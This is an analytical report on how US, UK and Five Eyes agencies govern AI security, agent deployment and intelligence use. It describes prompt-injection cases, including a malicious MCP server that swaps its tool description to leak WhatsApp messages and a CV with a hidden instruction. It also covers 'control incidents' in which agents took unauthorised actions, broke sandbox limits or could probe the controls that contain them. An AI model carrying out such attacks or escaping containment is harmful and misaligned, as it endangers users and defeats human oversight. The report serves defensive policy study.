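Two years earlier, the agencies had mostly worried about attacks on models. The AI Security Center produced its April 2024 deployment guidance with the FBI and the five agencies that later co-wrote the agent guidance, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). One of its main points, according to Rowe's *Deploying AI systems*, was that models are software and can contain vulnerabilities or malicious code like any other software. The aims of the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*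 (2024) included fixing known weaknesses and responding to malicious activity, which are familiar jobs for a security team.

The guidance then expanded to cover data in May 2025 and, in December 2025, operational technology, where a bad decision by an AI system can damage equipment.

Three weeks after the agent guidance, the NSA's AI Security Center published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which covers a common standard for connecting models to tools. The AI company Anthropic made the standard popular from November 2024. The contractor's agent might use MCP to reach the ticket system through a server, a program that provides the model with a set of tools.

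The NSA found that the protocol leaves many protections to whoever builds the connection. Checking a user's identity is optional, for example, and many versions keep poor logs or none. Approving a server also may not limit what it can do later. The contractor might approve a server that can only create tickets. If the server's developer later adds a tool that reads attachments, the agent may be able to use it without anyone approving the change.

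Researchers have shown how an attacker could exploit this. They connected an AI system to both a trusted tool for the messaging service WhatsApp and a malicious server. The server showed a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. This led the system to expose the user's messages without asking.

The NSA therefore recommends separating tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and running servers locally when the data is private. It also advises organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if they have vetted the tool, and to scan their networks for unapproved servers. This advice is more specific than the April guidance, and an engineer could act on much of it the same day.

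The joint statement of 22 June 2026 from the heads of the six agencies has a different subject, namely attackers who use AI. The text appears on the NSA's website as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The cyber chiefs expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months, and urged company boards to treat cyber security as a business risk. They asked organisations to

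- connect fewer systems to the internet
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- limit who can access critical systems
- rehearse their response to a breach.

The agencies also urged defenders to use AI, because attackers already do. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to Canadian organisations.

In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were copying American frontier models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The NSA described these campaigns as industrial in scale. The advisory dealt with theft, one of the AI Security Center's original concerns.

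The practices of October 2026 move furthest from that starting point, because they deal with agents that nobody attacked. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, developed them with the AI Security Center and CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents.

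The agencies use the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break through the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the harm, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target. Breaking into another organisation's system during a test would count, and the NSA (2026) also lists moving sensitive data and getting around network restrictions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a break-in would not count if an attacker tricked the agent into it through prompt injection, because the agent was following an instruction.

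The agencies ask companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISI and the AI Security Center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is quite a change for the NSA. Nakasone placed the centre in a cybersecurity office, and three years later it was asking for reports of failures that involved no adversary.

### Evidence on uptake

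There is little public evidence on whether organisations follow the April guidance. The law firm A&O Shearman summarised it within three weeks in *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), and both the NSA and ASD have referred readers back to it, but this doesn't show that any organisation tightened its agents' permissions. Some specialists may have missed the guidance, since the National Law Review's article describes the October practices as the government's first effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents, although the April guidance had been out for more than five months by then.

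In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 74% of respondents expected their companies to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, but only 21% reported a mature system for governing them, according to NDTV Profit's *The Hidden Cost Of Deploying Agentic AI For The Wrong Processes*. This gives some idea of the gap that the guidance would have to close, though the companies were describing themselves and may have meant different things by "mature". It is also unclear from the figures whether the 21% had used government guidance or written their own rules.

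Contracts could make the guidance binding on suppliers. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. One finding was that contracts needed stronger terms on incident reporting and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. This suggests that many contracts did not yet cover these basics properly, let alone details such as how often an agent's credentials should expire.

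Even companies with plenty of expertise have failed to contain their agents. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and about half of the cases affected an outside party. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, which may benefit from worries about agents. In Anthropic's case, test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Isolation is one of the standard controls in the April guidance, but some of the failures may have happened before the guidance came out, and a company can adopt a control and still set it up wrongly.

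The same writer objects that the October practices are for the companies that run the tests and offer little to the organisations their agents break into. He also points out that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. This is a fair criticism of the October document, but the April guidance covers identities and credentials at length, so an organisation likely to be attacked would have to read both.

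Other critics doubt human approval, the control that the agencies rely on most. In a report covered by Asianet Newsable's *Agentic AI*, the Actuaries Institute, an Australian professional body, argues that checking every interaction would defeat the purpose of having an agent. It also warns that companies may buy whichever agent gets through security review most easily, even if another does the job better. Mondaq's opinion article *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that the most advanced agents work too fast, and with too much data, for a person to follow them, so approval fails in the cases that need it most.

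The April guidance partly answers these objections. The agencies reserve human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and they acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. A clerk could easily keep up with the contractor's building repairs, but the objection still applies to a network of agents that moves money every second. The agencies' best answer there is probably their advice not to use agents for such work.

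The criticism that the advice is generic applies most to the June statement. The cyber chiefs anticipated it by writing that their recommended actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They have a point, since old systems without updates are easy targets however an attacker finds them. But an expert in Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) warned that organisations could not solve the problem by patching.

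The NSA published its sheet on the Model Context Protocol 18 months after Anthropic released the standard, and wrote that adoption had outpaced security. By then, many companies had connected their models to tools without the advice. Some delay is inevitable, because an agency can't describe weaknesses in real systems before people have built them.

NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling cyber incidents. It may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the May workshop warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react. If so, organisations will need agents that stop automatically when something goes wrong, as well as new procedures for responders.

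## GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain

Britain has no obvious counterpart to the NSA's AI Security Center. Several bodies share the work, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is separate from all of them.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does on AI |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | Intelligence agency | Uses AI in its own work and advises on it |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ | Publishes security advice and assesses threats that involve AI |
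| Government AI Security team | Government Digital Service | Advises departments on using AI securely |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) | Partnership of government, universities and a company | Research, and help for start-ups |
| Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) | Joint Intelligence Organisation | Sets standards for intelligence analysts |

In April 2024, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making* that the agency had to keep using AI to spot threats while also helping to make AI safe and secure. GCHQ gives most of its public advice through the NCSC.

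The NCSC is Britain's "technical authority" for cyber security, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK. Other officials rely on its technical judgement, but it is not a regulator and can't fine a company that ignores its advice. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend cyber regulation to new sectors and give the government more powers.

The NCSC says its assessment team combines classified reports with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources to produce judgements for policymakers. As with the NSA's guidance, readers can't tell which parts of these judgements came from secret intelligence.

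Government departments also have an AI security adviser outside the intelligence agencies. In April 2025 the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence* described the Government AI Security team as new and responsible for governance, advice, consultancy and investigating technical solutions. Departments have to follow the government's cyber security standard and its "Secure by Design" principles when they use AI, so they are less free than companies to ignore the team's advice. The team's size is unclear.

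### The NCSC's own advice

The NCSC co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance on agents, but some of its own advice is blunter. In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security specialists were misunderstanding prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older problem that they know how to fix.

The older problem concerns databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. On a badly built website, an attacker can type a command into the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by marking whatever a visitor types as data, so the database can never treat it as a command.

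A language model has no equivalent safeguard. It receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the two. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the outside text or training the model to give it less weight. But David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

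This goes beyond the advice on agents, because it also applies to a model that only reads and reports. In his example, a recruitment tool scores CVs, and an applicant hides an instruction in one to approve it for interview. He recommends a rule that he found in an online discussion between two developers: when a model reads something from an outsider, its permissions should drop to that outsider's level. The tool could then read the CV but not book the interview. The hidden text could still inflate the score, though, and mislead an employer who relies on it.

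David C also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after specialists first described them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

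The NCSC's advice on AI agents became more detailed during 2026. In May it told organisations that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, as DIGIT reported. On 20 August it published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions.

The August advice treats the agent as something that might find a way out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warned that agents could discover weaknesses in the very controls meant to contain them. It therefore told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards inside a model. For riskier uses, they should

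- run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with access only to what the task needs
- block all network connections except those on an approved list, where possible
- keep the agent's workspace apart from the servers that run the model
- name a person who is responsible for the agent and can intervene as it works.

They should also be able to "pull the plug", in the words of CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, which includes cutting the agent off from the model it runs on. At the contractor, someone would need to know how to do this on a Sunday night, when the two clerks are at home.

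The NCSC is still writing formal guidance to replace the August post. Publishing an interim version was sensible, given how late the NSA's sheet on the Model Context Protocol came.

The NCSC has been fairly restrained in its claims about attackers' use of AI. In 2025 it predicted that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more damaging up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods. Its annual review of November 2026 supports this so far. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This evidence covers only what the NCSC saw, and the most capable states are presumably the best at hiding their methods.

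If attackers are mostly doing familiar things faster, familiar defences are still the best response. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates as AI uncovers old flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was more hopeful about the long run. He suggested that AI's effect could be positive if software suppliers use AI tools themselves, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

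The government has started using frontier models to look for flaws in its code through the NCSC's Project DROMOS. techUK reports that the project's pilot found hundreds of potential issues, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were real. In June, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, made the stronger claim that models were finding flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

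The annual review also warns about "shadow AI", staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. Some staff move sensitive data to personal devices to use these tools, which attackers can exploit. Advice to hold back on using AI can therefore increase this risk if staff have no approved tool in the meantime.

Some of the NCSC's advice may also spread abroad. It wrote an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and announced in 2025 that the code would form the basis of a global standard from a European standards body. Foreign companies could then follow the NCSC's advice without having heard of it, because their customers ask for the standard.

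### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 at a NATO cyber defence conference in London. TechRound puts its government funding at £8.22 million. *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) lists four delivery partners: the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and Plexal, an innovation company.

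Each partner has a different job. The University of Oxford said at the start that five of its departments would support a first group of ten doctoral students, and that its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre would study AI supply chains. Queen's works with companies on security products that use AI. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Turing Institute does research for national security, and Plexal brings in businesses and investors.

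£8.22 million is a modest sum for this much work, about £2 million per partner if shared equally. The government expected its money to attract substantial investment from industry, but it is unclear how much has arrived.

LASR concentrates on supply chains, agents and the computing infrastructure that AI runs on. Supply chains matter because most organisations adapt a model that somebody else trained, and they inherit any fault or hidden behaviour in it.

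The public evidence of LASR's output is mostly a record of activities. LASR opened a call on supply-chain security in March 2026, with a July deadline, after an earlier call on infrastructure. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* announces the small companies chosen to work on supply-chain security. None of this shows whether LASR has made anyone's AI more secure. It is also early to judge the research, since doctoral students who started in 2025 would usually finish around 2028 or 2029.

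LASR has a commercial aim as well as a security one. This could help useful research reach the market, but it may also steer research towards problems whose solutions can be sold. A start-up would gain little from a finding that departments should avoid some use of AI, even though the departments would find it valuable.

### Commissioned studies

GCHQ has also paid for advice from outside government, including a 2020 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. For the study, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva consulted intelligence officials, police, companies, lawyers, academics and civil society groups. They saw many ways AI could make the agencies' existing work faster and better, but thought the agencies needed more policy and guidance on privacy and human rights.

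The study named three priorities for AI in intelligence analysis. One was processing language, sound and images, for example to translate a call or recognise a speaker. Another was sorting material from bulk collection. The third and most sensitive was analysing the behaviour of individuals, which raises privacy questions even when the model makes no mistakes.

A second study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), examined how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence" to ministers who have to act on it. The term means findings that come wholly or partly from machine learning. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes assessments for ministers and senior officials, commissioned the study from a research centre at the Turing Institute.

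The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers reviewed the literature, then held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials, who had to respond to assessments that drew on a fictional AI system.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI adds to the uncertainty in intelligence. A model's output is a probability calculation that incomplete or skewed data can distort, and it is often hard to see how the model reached it. Errors can also build up when one model feeds another. The researchers cite earlier work in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, as the world came to differ from their training data.

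People can add to these errors. If a minister first reads an AI warning of an imminent attack, it may affect how they read a calmer human analysis an hour later. Analysts may also let a model keep searching the kind of material where it has found things before. Checking everything by hand would help, but it could use up the time the model saved.

The researchers nevertheless warned against avoiding AI. Britain's standards require analysts to consider all relevant information, and there is now too much for people to read, so an analyst who refuses to use a good tool may miss something important.

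In the exercise, the officials examined AI findings much more sceptically than they usually would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They would use it to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion and partly shut out the others. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

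The study tested sixteen people in one invented scenario, so it can't show how ministers would behave in a real crisis, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have acted differently because they were being watched. The study also excluded deliberate attacks on AI systems, which ministers would need to know about because a hostile state that can poison a model can put a false finding in front of the cabinet.

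These studies are also less independent than their separate institutions might suggest. Alexander Babuta co-wrote both, first at RUSI and then as director of the Turing centre. Richard Carter, one of his co-authors on the second, had written an article on language models with GCHQ's chief data scientist. These connections probably gave the researchers better access to a secretive field, but GCHQ would benefit from hearing from people it doesn't know as well.

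Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. PHIA should write guidance on describing uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, and on when to tell decision-makers about AI at all.
2. Reports should stay readable for people without technical knowledge, with more detail on request.
3. The government's training academy for intelligence assessment should find out what training analysts need.
4. Ministers, senior officials and their staff should get basic briefings on AI and how the agencies check it.
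5. Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes decisions that rely on AI.
6. The government should set up formal accreditation for AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

The optional briefings are a clever idea because they would reach ministers when those ministers have a reason to listen. But a busy minister may skip anything optional, and those who know least about AI might be the most embarrassed to attend. It would be safer to schedule the briefing by default and let ministers decline it.

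It isn't clear whether the government adopted any of the six recommendations. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised in April 2024 to "carefully consider" the findings, but his party lost power less than three months later. In March 2025 PHIA published standards for analysts and a guide to expressing uncertainty. Neither mentions AI, which suggests that PHIA had not yet added the first recommendation to its public rules. Training and briefings could happen without a public record. MI6's search for an AI assurance adviser in 2026 fits the idea that each agency should check its own systems, although the recruitment may be unrelated to the study.

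### Telling a minister about a model's output

PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) already gives analysts most of what they need to describe a finding from AI. It asks them to state separately how probable a statement is and how much confidence they have in the analysis. Probability is given in fixed terms, where "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%, and "likely" 55 to 75%. Analytical confidence is rated high, moderate or low according to how solid the basis for the judgement is, so a judgement can be "likely" with low confidence.

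Suppose ministers must decide whether to evacuate a British embassy because a neighbouring state may be about to invade the host country. GCHQ has intercepted a radio call from a base near the border, and a model has matched the voice to the general who led the last invasion. A satellite image also shows his aircraft at the base.

The analyst starts with the model's error rates. In tests, it recognises the general in 95% of his calls and mistakes another officer for him in one call in a thousand. If the model has searched 10,000 calls and only five were his, it will produce about five correct matches and ten false ones, so only about one match in three will be right.

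Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce such figures to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. Here the model has performed steadily for two years, but most of its matches are wrong under these conditions, so the analyst gives it a low rating. That rating and all the other evidence then inform the wording of the whole assessment.

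The analyst thinks the aircraft is four times as likely to be there if the general is at the base as if he isn't. The match alone gave odds of two to one against him being there, and the aircraft changes these to two to one in favour, or about 67%. That falls within "likely", and the analyst uses the word instead of the number because the factor of four is a judgement and 67% would look more precise than it is.

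The note to the minister might read:

> The general is likely to be at the border base. Our confidence is low because this judgement rests partly on software that matched his voice to one radio call. On its own, such a match is wrong about two times in three. A satellite image of his aircraft at the base supports the match. A linguist who knows his voice could check the call by tonight. The software cannot be used to determine why he is there. There is a realistic possibility that he is preparing an attack, but our confidence in that is also low.

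The note mentions the software because the conclusion depends on it. Without the match, the aircraft might support no more than "unlikely", since the general's staff use it too. If AI had only translated the call and a linguist had checked the translation, the analyst could leave out the AI. Officials in the Turing study generally thought that most reports need to say only that AI played a part, but this minister is about to decide on an evacuation partly because of the match.

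Under the current standards, analysts should record the methods they use and "may" mention them in the report (PHIA, 2025). They should also tell readers which sources matter most to their main judgements, which would arguably cover the voice match. A clear rule for AI would be better, because an analyst in a hurry could read the provision on methods and miss the one on sources.

The error rates and test conditions would go in an annex. If the minister takes up the optional briefing, an expert could explain in ten minutes why a model that tested so well is usually wrong here. The minister might then decide to wait for the linguist, or to evacuate anyway because the embassy has only one road out.

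### Who owns the work

The British arrangement has several advantages. The NCSC can publish its advice while GCHQ keeps its methods secret. A department that has made an embarrassing mistake may find it easier to call the Government Digital Service than an intelligence agency. A spy agency that finds a flaw in a popular model may want to use it, but a university researcher will usually want to publish it. Several advisers are also less likely to all overlook the same problem.

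An obvious criticism is that no single body has overall responsibility. If the pensions service wanted a model to sort letters from the public and flag urgent ones, the Government AI Security team could advise on securing it, and the service could learn from the NCSC's article on prompt injection that someone might hide an instruction in a letter. But neither the team nor the NCSC is clearly responsible for deciding whether the model is good enough at spotting a pensioner who has run out of money. That decision would fall to the pensions service, which also wants to clear its backlog.

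Hughes and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024. The intelligence agencies had detailed policies on AI, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used and no process for accrediting them. The code of practice and the Government AI Security team have since filled part of this gap for security, but they do less to address reliability, which was the problem with the voice match.

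It can be hard to tell from outside who is responsible for even a flagship programme. Cyber Shield is a five-year plan for automated cyber defence across the country, in which the NCSC provides the platform and data, and industry builds the tools. techUK names the culture department as the NCSC's partner, while Futurescot names DSIT in its report on what appears to be the same plan. One of them is probably wrong, but companies that want to take part need to know which department to contact.

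Spreading the work across several bodies seems fine for research and advice, where some duplication does little harm. It works less well for approving systems, because each body can assume that another has checked them. The accreditation scheme proposed in the Turing study would be a reasonable compromise. Each organisation would test its own systems for the job at hand, and a central programme would set the minimum requirements and check that the testing was sound. The programme would need its own staff and budget, so the scheme is probably the hardest of the six recommendations to carry out.

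## The Pentagon's AI office and the CIA: units that promote adoption

The Pentagon's AI office is the main example of an American office that exists mostly to get AI into use. The CIA has no obvious single equivalent, but by mid-2026 it had reorganised much of its technology and purchasing so that officers would get new tools sooner. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has been working on common rules with a similar aim. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI, President Trump told all of them to speed up, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

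### The Pentagon's AI office

The Defense Department formed the office in late 2021 by merging several data and AI organisations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The office also took over two large programmes, Maven and Advana. Maven helps commanders make sense of battlefield data. Advana began as a tool for financial audits and is now the department's main data platform, renamed the War Data Platform. In July 2026 the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on that platform, ExecutiveGov reported.

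Since August 2025 the office has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. A defence official told MeriTalk that the move would not create "additional review layers". Avoiding extra review helps the office move quickly, but it also means one less chance for someone to say that a system isn't ready. MeriTalk also described a wave of departures among the office's senior leaders and technical staff since the start of Trump's second term, but did not say how many of them were testers.

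Cameron Stanley has led the office since January 2026. He came from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and had earlier run Project Maven. His predecessor, Douglas Matty, left to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme.

Also in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy that created a new post in the office to handle relations with the intelligence agencies. According to AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*, Robert Malpass, who holds the post, told a symposium in April that if intelligence agencies automate how they process and send out reports, the military commands that receive them need to invest as well. Otherwise, the commands would presumably get reports faster than they could handle them.

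At the same event, Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, advised people not to assume that whatever had blocked an AI project a year or two earlier still did. Malpass wanted leaders to start by working out how to make AI useful, instead of starting, as they had before, from "No, this is not possible". This advice is sensible when the obstacle was a missing data connection or an out-of-date rule, but less helpful when nobody knew how to test the system, because a change of attitude doesn't fix that.

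### GenAI.mil

The office's best-known product is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. A team in Michael's research and engineering office led its development, and the Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. Officials said it met the security standards for "controlled unclassified information", according to Perez, in *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*. The government restricts this material but does not classify it.

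The launch version of Gemini could use Google Search, which was meant to reduce wrong answers. That probably helps with public facts, such as the range of a commercial aircraft, but it would do little for a sergeant who asks how many spare rotors a depot has, because the answer isn't on the public web.

Michael justified the speed of the launch by saying there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI. Hegseth said the department was "pushing all of our chips in".

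In its November 2026 report on the office's new name, ExecutiveGov wrote that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents. The date of these figures is unclear. Malpass had already put the number of agents at 100,000 in April, so at least that figure may be many months old. The user count also doesn't distinguish people who logged in once from people who use the site every day.

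In May 2026 the office set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to put AI experts inside operational units for a 180-day pilot. Collins (2026), in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*, says an Air Force captain and an Army captain with backgrounds in analysis and cyber operations lead it. The stated purpose is to speed up adoption, including in live missions. But experts who spend months beside a tool's users will also see its errors, so the pilot could produce better evidence than the user count. If the pilot began when the office announced it, it would have ended in mid-November.

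Malpass said demand for training grew faster than the office had expected, so it had to add classes. He took this as a good sign. It probably is, but it also means many people got the tools before they had learned to use them.

### Testing what staff build

The office also offers Agent Builder, a tool that lets staff make their own agents with little or no code. They connect several small agents into a chain. For example, a supply officer might have one agent read the week's maintenance reports, a second summarise the shortages and a third draft the orders. AFCEA reports that the intelligence agencies can use the tool too.

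The Five Eyes agencies' warning that a small error can spread between agents applies to these chains. Suppose a report says that a squadron does not need new tyres until March, and the second agent omits "until March" from its summary. The third agent then leaves the tyres off every order. Testing the third agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it acted correctly on the summary it received.

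The office has a Test and Evaluation team for such problems. In April, Malpass said the team had been "working tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of what staff build with agents. Staff had already made 100,000 agents while the team was still working out how to judge them. AFCEA's account of the event mentions no test method, pass mark or result.

Malpass did say what the answer should depend on. An output in war-fighting needs a different level of trust from one in administration, and a workflow with human review is different from one that runs by itself. For four imaginary workflows, that might mean:

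| | A person reviews each output | The workflow runs by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | An agent summarises a meeting and the organiser corrects the summary. Occasional spot checks are enough. | An agent processes travel claims. The office measures its error rate and gives staff a way to complain. |
| Military operations | An agent ranks reports of enemy movements for an officer. Testers try it on past cases, and check whether officers notice planted mistakes. | An agent redirects a drone to follow a vehicle. Testers need results from realistic conditions, and someone must be able to stop it at once. |

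The team could not test every agent even if it had a perfect method. At one hour each, 100,000 agents would take a single tester more than fifty years. The team would have to limit what all agents can reach and save its detailed tests for the few that could do real damage. Most of the 100,000 are probably harmless, such as a tool that one person made to shorten emails. But the office would need a way to find the harmful ones, and the people who built them may not realise that they could do damage.

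The Defense Department was also giving conflicting advice. The NSA, which is part of the department, co-wrote the April guidance that limits agents to low-risk tasks. Three weeks after it came out, the department's AI office announced a task force to bring generative AI into battlefield decision-making. A unit commander who read both documents could reasonably ask which to follow. The task force's work doesn't have to involve agents, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but battlefield decisions are hard to call low-risk.

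Human review, the usual safeguard, may also be getting weaker. Mapes stressed that law and policy would guide the ethical use of AI, with a "human-in-the-loop". In June, however, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI initiate action while people monitor it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Until then, a person had taken the first step. The change would move some military workflows from the left column of the table to the right one, where testers need the most evidence. Instead of having to think about an action before starting it, the person would have to notice a mistake in time to stop it, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong.

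### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the agency "tested" these projects in areas such as data processing and translation, so the total probably includes trials that never led to regular use.

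Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much people were involved. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, whereas Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved, and The Decoder calls it "fully autonomous". If an analyst chose the question, gave the model the sources and checked the result, the report was a modest step beyond what many offices already do. But if nobody checked it before it reached a reader, the CIA skipped the step that catches invented facts. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject or says who read it.

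The next step is to build AI "coworkers" into the software that analysts use. Semafor puts this within two years. Ellis said that the coworkers would

- draft key judgments
- edit for clarity
- compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis
- sort incoming material and flag trends for a person to review.

"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. That is more plausible for editing than for the key judgments, the few sentences that state what the analysts have concluded. Suppose an analyst has forty reports about troops near a border and would have called an attack unlikely. If the software has already drafted "an attack is likely within a month", she has to find reasons to reject a conclusion she didn't reach. The CIA could reduce this risk by having analysts write their own judgments before comparing them with the software's.

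Checking drafts against the standards looks like a much safer use. The software might flag a paragraph where the analyst wrote "likely" without stating how confident she is. She can see at once whether the flag is correct, and a false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss.

Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents. That sounds like a bigger role than helping with drafts as a coworker, and it will be harder to supervise.

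CIA officials describe the limits on AI mainly in terms of who makes the decisions. The director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that "only people can decide which path to follow". Lakshmi Raman, the agency's chief AI officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* that people decide how much oversight a system gets, what risk to take and whether to continue at all. These principles are reasonable, but they leave open which tasks are off limits and how accurate a tool has to be. A person can have the final say and still approve whatever the software suggests. A rule that a named analyst must check every source before a report goes out would be easier to enforce. The CIA may well have classified rules of this kind.

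Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain how it uses AI, and that it was looking to use several suppliers. He named no company, but Anthropic had recently refused to lift restrictions on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Defense One reported. Hegseth then designated Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

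Using several suppliers would protect the CIA if one withdrew or changed its terms. It would also give the agency's testers more work, because they can learn little about one supplier's translation model from how well a rival's handles a dialect.

The CIA has added a fourth pillar to its AI strategy to directly support its core missions, including covert action and intelligence collection, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. In MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*, an official says the aim is to turn experimental tools into "reliable capabilities" for daily work. The agency could measure reliability, but he cites only "significant benefits".

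### Buying technology in six months

Ratcliffe made the fullest public case for speed on 30 June 2026, at a conference hosted by AWS. According to the CIA's text of the speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), he was impatient with how slowly the agency had adopted technology before he took over. It had needed up to 24 months to buy a new technology for general use and at least nine more to assess its security. The whole process often took three years or more, by which time the technology was out of date.

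The CIA announced a new framework in February 2026 to speed up purchasing. It centralises how the agency vets suppliers and authorises software, according to *CIA Unveils Acquisition Framework* (Edwards, 2026). Efstathia Fragogiannis, who leads the framework, came from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The CIA aims to complete most purchases within six months, and Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 in half a year. He also said the agency was passing decisions down to the lowest possible level.

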